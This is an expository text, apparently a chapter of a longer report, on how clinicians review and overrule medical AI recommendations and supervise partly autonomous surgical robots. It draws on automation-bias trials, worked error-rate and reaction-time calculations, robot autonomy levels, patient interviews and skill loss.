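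Clinicians therefore need to check that a source applies to the patient as well as that it matches the AI's answer. A guideline that recommends full-dose anticoagulants for pulmonary embolism would appear to support PE-TER, but Dr. Parker also needs to know whether it covers patients with a very small clot and a history of bleeding.

The format of an AI's explanation can also affect diagnostic accuracy. Spitzer and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans. Some worked without AI. The others saw an AI diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Only the step-by-step format clearly improved accuracy, by 12 percentage points over no AI.

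Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the AI's reasoning helped radiologists spot errors. When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the reasoning followed the diagnosis about 30% of the time, while those who saw a list of diagnoses followed its top suggestion 63% to 80% of the time. But radiologists who saw almost no explanation followed wrong diagnoses only 25% to 31% of the time, so the reasoning may not be what protected the first group. The experiment is better evidence against lists, which may make a physician less likely to think of a diagnosis that isn't listed.

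### Comparing the two, even when they agree

Dr. Parker should compare both her plan with PE-TER's and the evidence behind each, even when the plans match. If she and PE-TER both recommended a full dose because both had mistaken a flaw in the scan for a clot, their agreement would make her more confident without giving her any new evidence. Pozzi and colleagues call this problem "false confirmation", a term they take from Rosenbacke and colleagues. They object to rules that require an explanation only when a physician and an AI disagree.

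Agreement means more when the two sides have used different information. It means very little if the AI received the physician's answer first.

### Resolving a disagreement

Pozzi and colleagues use "disagreement" to mean only that the AI's output differs from the course the clinician prefers. They criticise three general rules for dealing with disagreement but accept that each may be right in some cases.

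Under the deference rule, the clinician follows the AI because it may have learned from the judgments of many experts and may be more accurate than she is. This is quick, but PE-TER lacks some of the information Dr. Parker has. The patient looks stable and has told her about bad experiences with anticoagulants. She also has to explain the decision to the patient, which is difficult if her only reason is that the system recommended it.

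The overruling rule lets the clinician make the final decision. Pozzi and colleagues object that laws and guidelines do not specify when she should overrule the system, and that a clinician who rejects every output that conflicts with her own judgment gets no benefit from it. This is a better argument against routine overruling than against the power to overrule. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, for example, gives the overseer this power but does not instruct her to use it whenever she disagrees.

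Pozzi and colleagues found little research on patients harmed when clinicians wrongly overruled an AI, so they use the example of a rollercoaster crash in which staff had overridden a computerised safety system. The CORA experiment offers some medical evidence. Physicians did not adopt the right answer in 61 of the 171 cases in which CORA was right and they were initially wrong.

The philosophers Kempt and Nagel propose a third rule, under which the physician must ask a colleague for a second opinion whenever an AI's diagnosis contradicts hers. Two physicians can exchange reasons and share responsibility. But a pulmonary embolism needs prompt treatment, and the colleague may disagree with both the physician and the AI. If there is time for a second opinion, it will be most useful when the colleague assesses the patient before hearing either recommendation.

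Pozzi and colleagues say the clinician should ask why the recommendations differ before she decides what to do. The table applies their distinctions to Dr. Parker's case and includes some responses they don't propose.

| What differs | In this case | What Dr. Parker can do |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence | PE-TER used the scan, while she has also examined and talked to the patient | Enter the missing facts, repeat a test or order another |
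| The weight of the evidence | Both take the earlier bleeding into account, but it counts for more in her plan | Find out what bleeding risk the recommendation assumes, and ask a specialist if there is time |
| The values at stake | PE-TER's plan reduces the risk from the clot, and hers reduces the risk of bleeding | Ask which risk matters more to the patient |

Dr. Parker could also change her plan without adopting PE-TER's. In one version of the case, she prescribes a short course of anticoagulants, which carries a lower bleeding risk than the full treatment.

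An experiment on sepsis suggests that such adjustments can work. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 critical care physicians to choose combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. The cases were difficult, and five experts had already rated every possible choice. Physicians who saw a single AI recommendation made an optimal choice 56% of the time, compared with 32% if they had always followed the AI. Physicians without AI made an optimal choice 47% of the time, but the difference from those who saw a recommendation was not statistically significant.

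When the AI's recommendation was poor, many physicians chose a treatment one step away from it, and these treatments were optimal far more often than those further away. One participant reported spending more time on the patient because it felt as if "someone else was watching over me". Like the radiologists, physicians who saw several options tended to pick one of them whether or not it was good.

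Adjusting a recommendation works for doses and durations, which a physician can change by degrees. When the disagreement is about whether a patient has cancer, a further test is more useful than a compromise.

Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol could handle every disagreement. They are probably right, but a doctor on a night shift still needs a default. A hospital could tell her to get the missing evidence first if the patient can safely wait. If not, she could choose the plan whose failure staff would notice sooner and treat more easily.

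### Deciding with the patient and recording the reason

*Automation complacency* (Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that healthcare decisions belong to patients, and that clinicians help them decide. Dr. Parker should ask what matters to the patient before she sees PE-TER's recommendation. The patient's fear of another bleed is evidence for Dr. Parker's own plan, and she may ask about that fear in a leading way once she has read "full dose". She can discuss the treatment options only after seeing the recommendation, when she knows what they are.

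Facts that patients mention in passing can overturn a recommendation. Saadeh and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that classifies a patient as fit to go home with physiotherapy, although the patient cannot walk even on level ground and lives in a building with stairs at the entrance and up to the bedroom.

According to Pozzi and colleagues, a physician who agrees with the AI on the diagnosis but disagrees on the treatment also has a duty to be open with the patient. Dr. Parker must tell the patient about the clot and monitor it, even if she recommends no drug. She should explain the risks of both plans, but she does not have to ask the patient to choose between her and the AI.

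The record should have two parts. She writes her provisional plan before she sees the output, and her reason for the final decision afterwards. For example:

- **Before:** Small clot, stable, previous gut bleed. Monitor, no anticoagulant.
- **After:** PE-TER recommends full dose. Patient accepts a short course but not full treatment because of the earlier bleed. Review in one week.

If she writes both parts at the end, she may misremember what she first thought. Saadeh and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which nearly half of the errors clinicians made with AI assistance were associated with its misleading effect, yet the clinicians interviewed denied that it had misled them. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* also suggests, as an idea to test, documenting the independent judgments of the clinician and the model before either can influence the other.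 Such records would also let a hospital count how often its clinicians correct the AI and how often they wrongly reject it.

### What wrong advice does to trained physicians

Training alone does not make a physician a reliable reviewer. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

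Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The share of correct leading diagnoses was also 18 percentage points lower with flawed advice, after adjustment.

These averages probably understate how much a wrong recommendation harms the performance of a physician who reads it. Half of the advice in the flawed group was sound, so if the whole loss came from the other half, it was about 28 points per flawed case. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all. But the trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians would have done better with no advice than with advice that was wrong half the time.

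Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the trial shows the ordinary effect of wrong information. The trial cannot rule this out, because nobody received the same errors from a human colleague. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* describes an earlier study by Gaube and colleagues that made that comparison. Inaccurate advice lowered physicians' accuracy whether they believed it came from an AI or a radiologist.

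The reply is therefore plausible, and it affects which remedy a hospital should choose. Warnings about AI might be enough if physicians trusted machines too much, but if wrong advice from any source misleads them, they need better ways to recognise it. AI errors remain serious even if the reply is right, because a faulty model can mislead every physician who uses it, whereas a mistaken colleague misleads only a few people.

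Experience partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

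A second trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy for automation bias. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians worked on six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations again contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic-light signal based on the average judgment of three other language models. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher than those of the other physicians (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

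This is encouraging because the warning appears on the case that needs more attention. But the researchers measured the quality of reasoning, not how many errors the physicians caught. A traffic light also works only if the other models do not make the same mistake. A green light on a wrong answer could do as much harm as a convincing citation.

### When review lowers the error rate

Review can remove errors, but it can also add them when a clinician rejects a correct recommendation. Suppose the AI is wrong in a share *p* of cases. Reviewers correct a share *d* of its errors and wrongly override a share *f* of its correct outputs. The errors that remain are those the reviewers miss, *p*(1 − *d*), plus those they introduce, (1 − *p*)*f*:

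final error rate = *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

If the AI is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, reviewers who correct half of its errors (*d* = 0.5) and wrongly override 2% of its correct outputs (*f* = 0.02) will fix 50 errors and add 18. This leaves 68 errors, so review cuts the error rate from 10% to 6.8%. If the AI is wrong in only 20 of 1,000 cases, the same reviewers correct 10 errors and add about 20, so the error rate rises from 2% to about 3%.

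Review lowers the error rate only if *pd* is greater than (1 − *p*)*f*, which is the same as:

*p* > *f* / (*d* + *f*)

For these reviewers, the threshold is 0.02 / 0.52, or about 3.8%. When the AI's error rate is below that, they do more harm than good by this measure, even though they wrongly override only one correct output in fifty.

The counts that Chanda and colleagues report from the CORA experiment imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions and that physicians reached the right answer in 31 of those, so *d* was about 34%. CORA was right in the other 644, but physicians still ended with a wrong answer in 67, so *f* was about 10%. With these values, review would have lowered the error rate only if CORA had been wrong more than about 24% of the time, but it was wrong 12.5% of the time.

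The table compares this result with two other experiments. For sepsis, "wrong" means a choice the experts did not consider optimal, and "physicians using AI" are those who saw a single recommendation.

| Experiment | AI alone, wrong | Physicians alone, wrong | Physicians using AI, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin disease questions (Chanda and colleagues) | 12.5% | 29% | 17% |
| Complex sepsis cases (Sivaraman and colleagues) | 68% | 53% | 44% |
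| Heart sounds, most reliable AI (Neely) | 10% | – | 19% |
| Heart sounds, least reliable AI (Neely) | 100% | – | 42% |

Physicians improved on the AI's answers when the AI performed poorly and made them worse when it performed well. The formula predicts this pattern, although the tasks differ too much for a precise comparison.

It also changes the result of the earlier example, in which a hospital reviews only its 60 most difficult cases a day and the reviewer is assumed to be perfect. The AI was wrong in 4% of those cases, barely above the 3.8% threshold. Reviewers with *d* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.02 would reduce the expected errors in them only from 2.4 to about 2.35 a day. If they also reviewed the 240 routine cases, the expected errors there would rise from 0.6 to about 5 a day.

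A hospital could respond by having a second clinician check overrides. In the example with a 2% error rate, reviewers override about 30 of 1,000 outputs, and 20 of those overrides are mistakes. The second clinician would review only those 30 cases. If she reversed every mistaken override and kept every good one, 10 errors would remain instead of 30. This is a good use for Kempt and Nagel's rule if the patient can wait.

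The formula leaves out how serious each error is. At a 2% error rate, reviewers add about two errors for each one they correct, so review still reduces total harm if the errors they correct are, on average, more than twice as harmful as those they add. This could easily be the case if reviewers catch tenfold overdoses and the errors they add are small changes to a safe dose.

It also treats *d* and *f* as fixed, although both depend on the reviewer, the design of the software and the time available. They may also change with *p*, since a clinician who has seen 200 correct outputs in a row may check the next one less carefully. Some of the AI's errors will occur in difficult cases that also mislead physicians, so a hospital cannot estimate *d* by planting easy errors.

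Finally, the formula counts each decision as either right or wrong. It cannot account for Dr. Parker's short course of anticoagulants, which might be better than either original plan, or for a patient who reasonably prefers the option an expert panel would rank second. It also omits patients for whom the system should have raised an alert but did not.

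## Supervising a surgical robot that acts on its own

A surgeon supervising a robot, unlike a physician reviewing a recommendation, may have only a second or two to intervene, because the instrument is already moving inside the patient. Her task in that time depends on whether the robot copies her hand movements or carries out steps itself.

With the widely used da Vinci robot, the surgeon sits at a console and moves hand controls, and small instruments inside the patient copy her movements. If she lets go, they stop. Humanoid robots can also work this way. In 2026, UC San Diego reported that surgeons had operated on live pigs by remotely controlling humanoid robots.

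The TSolution One is a robot for knee and hip replacement. According to *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, its software designs an operation for the patient's anatomy, and the robot then prepares the bone itself while the surgeon watches the monitor and the cutting tool. It keeps cutting unless she intervenes. Under this supervised autonomy, she has to recognise a bad movement and stop it in time, rather than make each movement well herself as she does with the da Vinci.

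### The scale from level 0 to level 5

Researchers grade surgical robots on a scale that *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* traces to self-driving cars. The names in the table come from *At the cutting edge* (Khanna, Raison and colleagues, 2025). The examples for levels 4 and 5 are hypothetical. The level numbers do not correspond to the A0 to A4 levels for decision-support software.

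| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Nothing | Operates with ordinary instruments | Keyhole surgery by hand |
| 1, robot assistance | Follows or steadies the surgeon's movements | Controls every movement | The da Vinci |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out preset actions for a particular task | Chooses the task and starts it | CorPath GRX, which makes some automatic movements while a doctor steers instruments through blood vessels |
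| 3, conditional autonomy | Produces a plan for the patient and carries it out | Approves the plan, watches and can intervene | TSolution One |
| 4, high autonomy | Performs a whole procedure | Supervises | A robot that removes an appendix from first cut to last stitch while a surgeon watches |
| 5, full autonomy | Performs a whole procedure unsupervised | Nothing | The same robot on a spacecraft with no surgeon aboard |

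Papers sometimes put the same robot or procedure at different levels of autonomy. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* puts the AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a jet of water, at level 2, while Khanna's article puts it at level 3. The first paper puts bone milling at level 3, but *Surgery 4.0* puts it at level 4. *Surgery 4.0* also puts laser eye surgery at level 4, because the laser reshapes the eye by itself once the surgeon has set it up.

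*Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* explains that international guidance on medical electrical equipment divides autonomy into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. In bone milling, the software generates the plan, the surgeon selects it, the robot executes it and the surgeon monitors. A hospital that records who performs each function knows what its surgeon has to do, which it would not learn from a label such as "level 3" or "level 4".

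### Robots cleared in the United States

*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* identified 49 surgical robots that the FDA cleared from 2015 to 2023. Of these, 42 (86%) were at level 1, four (8%) at level 2, three (6%) at level 3 and none higher. One of the level 3 robots mills bone, one takes prostate biopsies and one harvests hair follicles for transplants. Only 19 of the 49 robots had data from clinical testing, but these included all three at level 3.

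The FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" since 2015, to stress that the surgeon keeps direct and continuous control. The term fits the da Vinci well but not the TSolution One. With robots at levels 2 and 3, the surgeon limits risk by deciding which automated actions to allow, but the review warns that this may not be enough for more autonomous robots.

The FDA has since cleared others. Becker's Spine Review's *6 spine, orthopedic robots in the headlines* lists two from 2025: the mBôs, a knee replacement robot from Monogram Technologies, and the Dynamis, a spine surgery robot with two arms for guiding the surgeon and one for navigation. In November 2025, the FDA cleared a new version of Zimmer Biomet's ROSA Knee robot (Zimmer Biomet, 2025). In February 2026, *Hugo robot-assisted surgery system launches on US market* (Clarke, 2026) reported the first commercial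 case in the United States for Medtronic's Hugo, which is cleared for urology. The case was a prostate removal at the Cleveland Clinic.

The surgeon controls Hugo, so it belongs at level 1. The mBôs is harder to place. Zimmer Biomet, which acquired Monogram, describes the cleared version as semi-autonomous and expects to sell it with its own implants by early 2027. In November 2026, Zimmer Biomet (2026) announced a new technology category called "Surgeon-Guided Autonomy". A hospital considering such a product would still have to ask who generates, selects, executes and monitors each step.

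### Experiments on soft tissue

Bone keeps its shape while a robot cuts it, but intestine shifts with each breath and stretches when an instrument touches it. A robot that sews intestine therefore has to keep correcting its movements.

In 2016, Shademan and colleagues used the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) to join two ends of intestine in pigs. *Supervised Autonomous Robot Performs Soft Tissue Surgery* (In Compliance Magazine) reported that this was the first time a supervised autonomous robot had operated on soft tissue in a living subject. Surgeons supervised while the robot sewed. According to *From the operating room to the cloud* (Yadav, Balkhy and Gundeti, 2026), STAR's stitches were more consistent than those surgeons made by hand.

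In 2022, a later version of STAR repeated the operation as keyhole surgery, in four pigs according to TechRound. It tracked the tissue with a camera and near-infrared markers, timed its movements to the animal's breathing, and used a force sensor to keep the right tension on the thread. Khanna and colleagues write that the surgeon could choose one of the robot's stitching plans, change it and then have the robot carry it out. They call the results comparable to manual keyhole surgery. Axel Krieger, one of STAR's developers, considers them better, but four pigs are too few to show whether he is right.

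After its work on suturing, Krieger's team at Johns Hopkins turned to gallbladder surgery. The robot in Kim and colleagues' *SRT-H* (2025) clipped and cut the duct and artery in eight pig gallbladders outside the body. The Robot Report describes a sequence of 17 tasks, which the robot learned from captioned videos of surgeons operating on pig cadavers. One AI model generates instructions in ordinary language and another converts them into movements. The first can also generate a correction when the second makes a mistake.

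The robot succeeded with all eight gallbladders. People gave it routine help, but nobody corrected its movements or took over. It was slower than a surgeon, though Fierce Biotech's *Johns Hopkins’ AI-powered, voice-controlled robot performs autonomous surgery* reports that it moved more smoothly. With only eight trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 31% at the 95% confidence level. The test also did not involve a living patient, who would breathe and could bleed to death.

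Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, trained a robot to remove a rabbit's appendix using 849 recorded demonstrations by surgeons on four live rabbits, then tested it on four other live rabbits. The surgeon placed the instruments, compared their position with the demonstrations, and handed over control. While the robot operated, the surgeon pressed a key to tell it which stage it had reached, and could take back control at any moment.

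The robot completed three of the four operations in 15 to 34 seconds each, including cutting through the appendix with an instrument that passes an electric current through the tissue. In the fourth rabbit, an automatic limit on the arm's joints stopped the robot before it touched anything, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four animals survived the week of observation.

The surgeon had to tell the robot which stage the operation had reached, because the AI model meant to recognise the stage agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time. The robot chose its own movements, but a person told it what they were for, so it was much less independent than "a robot removed an appendix" suggests.

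*Supervised Autonomous Bimanual Suction and Cauterization for Bleeding Control* (Fan, Eagleson et al., November 2026) describes a robot that clears blood with one arm and seals the wound with the other. On seven injuries to spleens outside the body, it sealed an average of 82.9% of the bleeding surface under human oversight. A surgeon would have to find and treat the rest, since an unsealed patch can keep bleeding. Fan and colleagues want such robots partly because trauma patients cannot always get help in time. But if the robot needs a surgeon to supervise it, it does little for a patient with no surgeon nearby.

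Other tasks, such as controlling the camera, are easier to supervise. Pointing the camera the wrong way blocks the surgeon's view but does not cut tissue. In *Autonomous Laparoscope Control through Unified Mechanics-Based Representation of Multimodal Intraoperative Information* (2026), a robot held the camera during an operation on a live pig and kept it pointed at the instruments, which the surgeon moved by hand. The surgeon could also guide the camera by its handle.

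### Autonomous steps in human patients

Robots have for years carried out steps of laser eye surgery, hair transplants, knee replacement and radiosurgery in patients, usually by following a surgeon's plan. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) says that autonomous surgery remains largely confined to academic research, which is true of the soft-tissue experiments but not of these procedures.

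MedTech Dive reports that Monogram completed the first "fully autonomous" knee replacement with a robotic saw in Ahmedabad, India, as part of a trial that began in July 2025. The trial will include 102 knee replacements, with three months of follow-up. "Fully autonomous" is the company's phrase and probably refers to the sawing. It does not establish that the operation was unsupervised, and Monogram's chief medical officer said he had watched the operation.

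### What the supervising surgeon has to do

If a robot clips and cuts the duct and artery of a patient's gallbladder on its own, the supervising surgeon has to approve the plan, confirm the anatomy, watch the robot, and be ready to pause it, take over, or finish the operation by hand.

When the surgeon approves the plan, she decides which steps the robot may carry out, where the clips go, and how far the instruments must stay from the main bile duct. The AquaBeam robot already works this way. The surgeon marks the outline, angle and depth of the tissue to remove, and the robot cannot operate outside those limits.

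The plan should also define the roles of the people in the room. In *The robotic PIANO*, Marano, Barone and colleagues (2026) say surgical teams should establish who may permit an action, start it, veto it, hand over control and rescue the patient. They argue that even a technically capable function is unsafe if it is unclear who may override it or recover from its failure. For the gallbladder operation, a sensible rule might be that anyone can stop the robot but only the surgeon can restart it.

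Next, she confirms the anatomy. Surgeons clear away tissue until they have the "critical view of safety", in which they can see that only two structures, the duct and the artery, enter the gallbladder. This check matters just as much with a robot, because it could clip the wrong duct even if it places the clip perfectly.

She also has to check that the robot has located these structures correctly and is ready to start. *Mini-review on Human-centered Assurance in Robot-assisted Orthopedics and Neurosurgery* (Cho, Zou and colleagues, 2026) divides such checks into what a robot senses, what it plans and how it moves. According to the review, researchers have given comparatively little thought to how surgeons can verify these things, even though surgeons keep full legal and ethical responsibility for the outcome. In two of the three successful operations in the rabbit experiment, the surgeon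 went ahead even though the instruments were outside the range of the demonstrations on two of six measures at handover. A hospital should decide in advance whether such a mismatch is a reason to wait.

While the robot works, the surgeon has to watch the instruments and know what they will do next. The written instructions inside the Johns Hopkins system could help. If one such as "clip the artery" appeared on her screen before the arm moved, she could stop the robot before it approached the wrong structure. But Marano and colleagues warn that concentrating on a console can make a surgeon less aware of the rest of the room, so someone else must watch the patient's blood pressure and the parts of the robot outside the body.

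Pausing the robot is the easiest way to intervene because the surgeon does not yet need to know what to do instead. It works well before a clip closes but less well halfway through a cut, when the patient may already be bleeding. The surgeon should therefore pause as soon as she has doubts, even if most of her pauses turn out to be unnecessary.

Taking over is harder because the surgeon has to know where each instrument is and what it is holding before she moves it, and her own movements may be less precise than the robot's. Yee and colleagues measured how far each instrument strayed from the point where it entered the rabbit's body, and set a safety limit of 5 mm. Under the robot's control, the instruments never strayed more than 0.84 mm, and every reading above 5 mm that day came while a person was controlling the arms remotely. Khanna and colleagues therefore recommend training surgeons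 both to recognise a robot's errors and to take over from it.

The supervising surgeon sometimes has to abandon the robot and convert to manual surgery. The team needs the right instruments within reach and clear criteria for when to convert. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) describes two gallbladder removals in pigs for which the criteria were set beforehand. The surgeons would convert if the animal became unstable, if they could not see or reach well enough to continue safely, or if the robot's technical limits prevented safe completion. They completed both operations with the robot. Such criteria would also suit an autonomous robot, provided the surgeon can still do the operation by hand.

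### Pedals, confidence thresholds and forbidden zones

Engineers can make supervision easier by having the robot stop or refuse to move under certain conditions. *Human-Supervised AI-Driven Smart Actuator System for Minimally Invasive Surgical Robotics* (Saxena and Saxena, 2025) combines several such safeguards in a conceptual robot design.

One safeguard is a pedal that the surgeon must hold down for the robot to move. The robot stops if she lifts her foot, faints or walks away. Lifting a foot should be quicker than reaching for the controls, but the pedal does not help her notice a mistake. After a hundred uneventful operations, she might keep her foot down out of habit, as a tired doctor might sign every order without checking it.

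A confidence threshold makes the robot stop when its AI model is too uncertain. For example, the robot might place a clip only if the model is at least 95% confident that it has identified the duct. This helps only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong, because the robot will still place the clip if the model is 99% confident about the wrong duct.

Engineers can also program a forbidden zone, a type of "virtual fixture", around a structure that the robot must not touch. A separate safety filter can block any intended movement that would enter the zone. Forbidden zones suit bone surgery because the bone stays where the robot's map shows it. A blood vessel in soft tissue may move, and then the zone has to move with it.

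Irreversible actions deserve additional checks. The rabbit robot could apply current to cut tissue only when five conditions were met: the AI model's signal was strong enough, the signal occurred twice in a row, the jaws of the cutting instrument were closed, the system was armed, and an operator's safety lock permitted the cut. The jaws were closed in every recorded moment of cutting. But the surgeon still had to judge whether they had closed on the right tissue, because none of the five conditions established this.

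### How much time the surgeon has to take over

A simple calculation shows why these safeguards matter. All the numbers are illustrative, and they assume that the robot stops instantly.

Suppose a robot's cutting tool is 10 mm from a blood vessel and starts moving towards it by mistake at 5 mm per second. It will reach the vessel in 2 seconds. If the surgeon needs 1.5 seconds to notice and 1 second to take control, she can stop the tool only after 2.5 seconds, half a second too late. Supervision alone fails here even if she is attentive, well trained and fully authorised to intervene.

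It can work only if:

distance / speed > time to notice + time to take control

At a distance of 10 mm, the robot must move slower than 10 / 2.5 = 4 mm per second. The table shows the effect of a slower speed, a pedal or a forbidden zone. With the pedal, the surgeon needs only 0.3 seconds to stop the robot once she has noticed the mistake.

| Arrangement | Tool would reach the vessel after | Robot stops after | Result |
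|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm per second, surgeon takes control | 2 seconds | 2.5 seconds | The tool hits the vessel |
| 2.5 mm per second, surgeon takes control | 4 seconds | 2.5 seconds | The tool stops 3.75 mm away |
| 5 mm per second, surgeon releases a pedal | 2 seconds | 1.8 seconds | The tool stops 1 mm away |
| 5 mm per second, forbidden zone of 3 mm around the vessel | 2 seconds | 1.4 seconds | The tool stops 3 mm away |

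The forbidden zone is the only one of these that does not depend on the surgeon's reactions, because the robot stops before she has noticed the mistake. But suppose the vessel has shifted 4 mm closer to the tool than the robot's map shows. The tool will reach it after 6 mm, which is 1 mm before the mapped edge of the zone. At 5 mm per second this takes 1.2 seconds, too little time for the surgeon to intervene, but at 2 mm per second it takes 3 seconds, and she can stop the robot in time. A low speed is therefore a useful backup for a forbidden zone.

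Slowing the robot throughout an operation would make the operation much longer, but the robot could instead slow down only near important structures. A 100 mm movement takes 20 seconds at 5 mm per second and 40 seconds at 2.5 mm per second. If the robot slows to 2.5 mm per second only for the last 20 mm, the movement takes 24 seconds.

Real speeds can be much higher than in this example. The controller in the rabbit experiment allowed up to 50 mm per second. At that speed, a tool moves 10 mm in 0.2 seconds, which is too fast for any surgeon to notice a mistake and take control. For movements near that speed, protection had to come from the automatic limits and from what the surgeon had checked before handing over control.

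Distance between the surgeon and the patient also adds delay. Yadav and colleagues expect that some surgeons will supervise autonomous robots remotely. They describe a 2026 operation in which a surgeon in Guyana controlled a robot in India with a network delay of about 0.3 seconds. If the same delay applied to releasing the pedal, the robot would stop after 2.1 seconds instead of 1.8, and the tool would hit the vessel. Someone at the bedside would also need to be able to stop the robot and finish the operation if the connection failed.

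The surgeon may need more than 1.5 seconds to notice an error. A robot approaching a vessel may be about to clip it, so she may recognise a mistake only when the tool passes the place where it should have stopped. Her reactions will also be slower on some days than on others. If the tool moves at 2.5 mm per second, she has up to 3 seconds to notice. A hospital should therefore measure reaction times in simulations, including late in long operations, and set speeds that allow for slow reactions, not just average ones.

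*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes three ways to control autonomous weapons that could also help hospitals choose among these safeguards. Under "boxed" autonomy, people confine the system to set limits. Under "denied" autonomy, a person controls every critical event. Under "supervised" autonomy, people monitor throughout and intervene when necessary. A robot that removes gallbladders could use all three. Forbidden zones would confine it. The surgeon would be in the loop for each cut, authorising it after seeing where the blades are, and would supervise the slower, reversible movements in between without approving each one.

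### What patients expect of the surgeon

In *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, Wu, Varnado and colleagues (2026) interviewed 50 people who had undergone surgery at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. All of them expected the surgeon to be physically present even if a robot carried out the surgical actions, so remote supervision would not meet their expectations. They also expected the surgeon to stay actively involved, oversee decisions, adapt to what happened during the operation and intervene if necessary.

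Just over half of interviewees (56%) were quite or extremely willing to have semi-autonomous robotic surgery. According to the main text, 43% were highly willing to let the robot control the instruments, but only 14% were highly willing to let it control decisions that could leave them disabled. This suggests that they cared more about who made the important decisions than about who controlled the instruments. The interviews were about hypothetical surgery and took place at one hospital, so the percentages are a rough guide.

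One woman feared a glitch that "might make it too late for the surgeon to correct". The takeover calculation shows that her fear is reasonable and that a surgeon's presence alone does not remove the danger. Almost all participants (98%) wanted to know how the robot would be used, and 74% wanted to know how the surgeon would handle a system failure. An honest answer would include which steps the surgeon can stop in time and which depend on automatic safeguards. Some patients also worried that surgeons who relied on robots would lose the skill to finish an operation without them.

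### Who leads the team

Granados and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*, expect surgeons to remain "procedural leaders", responsible for supervision, coordination and high-level decisions. They also expect scrub nurses, who handle the instruments during an operation, to oversee assistive robots, and circulating nurses to coordinate robots that fetch supplies.

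They warn that AI could dilute the surgeon's authority. If a model recommends one course and the surgeon prefers another, the team may not know who is in charge. But they also warn that surgeons who see themselves as the only decision-maker can cause disasters by ignoring colleagues' concerns. Both problems are easier to manage if the team separates the power to stop a robot from the power to direct it. A nurse who sees a clip closing on the wrong duct should be able to press stop without persuading anyone first, and the surgeon should decide what happens next.

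The surgeon's role as leader may also conflict with her role as supervisor. To coordinate the team and make high-level decisions, she has to look up from the screen and talk to people. But when the robot is 2 seconds from a blood vessel, she has to keep watching. She can do both only if the robot pauses when she looks away, or if another qualified person takes over watching and everyone in the room knows who that is.

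## Keeping the skill to overrule the system and work without it

If a robot stops halfway through a gallbladder removal, the surgeon can finish only if she still knows how to do the operation by hand. She also needs that skill to recognise when the robot is about to clip the wrong duct. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a guide for sonographers, similarly warns that people who have learned to measure anatomy on ultrasound only with AI may be unable to tell when it is wrong.

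Airlines learned from accidents that pilots need to keep the skill to fly without automation. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2013 crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 in San Francisco. The pilots relied on an automatic system to control the aircraft's speed, but they had set it up wrongly and did not notice as the aircraft became too slow to fly. The paper adds that pilots who have lost manual skill tend to be slower to spot a problem and less ready to take over.

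### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes three problems with clinicians' skills. In "deskilling", clinicians lose some of a skill they no longer use, as may have happened to a 55-year-old surgeon who has opened hundreds of abdomens but none in the past six years. In "never-skilling", they never learn the skill, as may be true of a 30-year-old colleague who trained entirely on robots. In "mis-skilling", they learn bad habits from wrong AI output.

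The older surgeon's problem is easier to find and treat. *AI as Teammate* (2026) points out that a department can compare her performance with her earlier results, and that restoring the practice AI displaced is, in principle, a simple remedy. The younger surgeon has no earlier results for comparison, so his department will discover the gap in his skills only if it tests him against a fixed standard, or when he first has to open an abdomen in an emergency.

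### The Polish colonoscopy study

The most discussed evidence of deskilling in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI software can help by marking suspicious areas on the screen.

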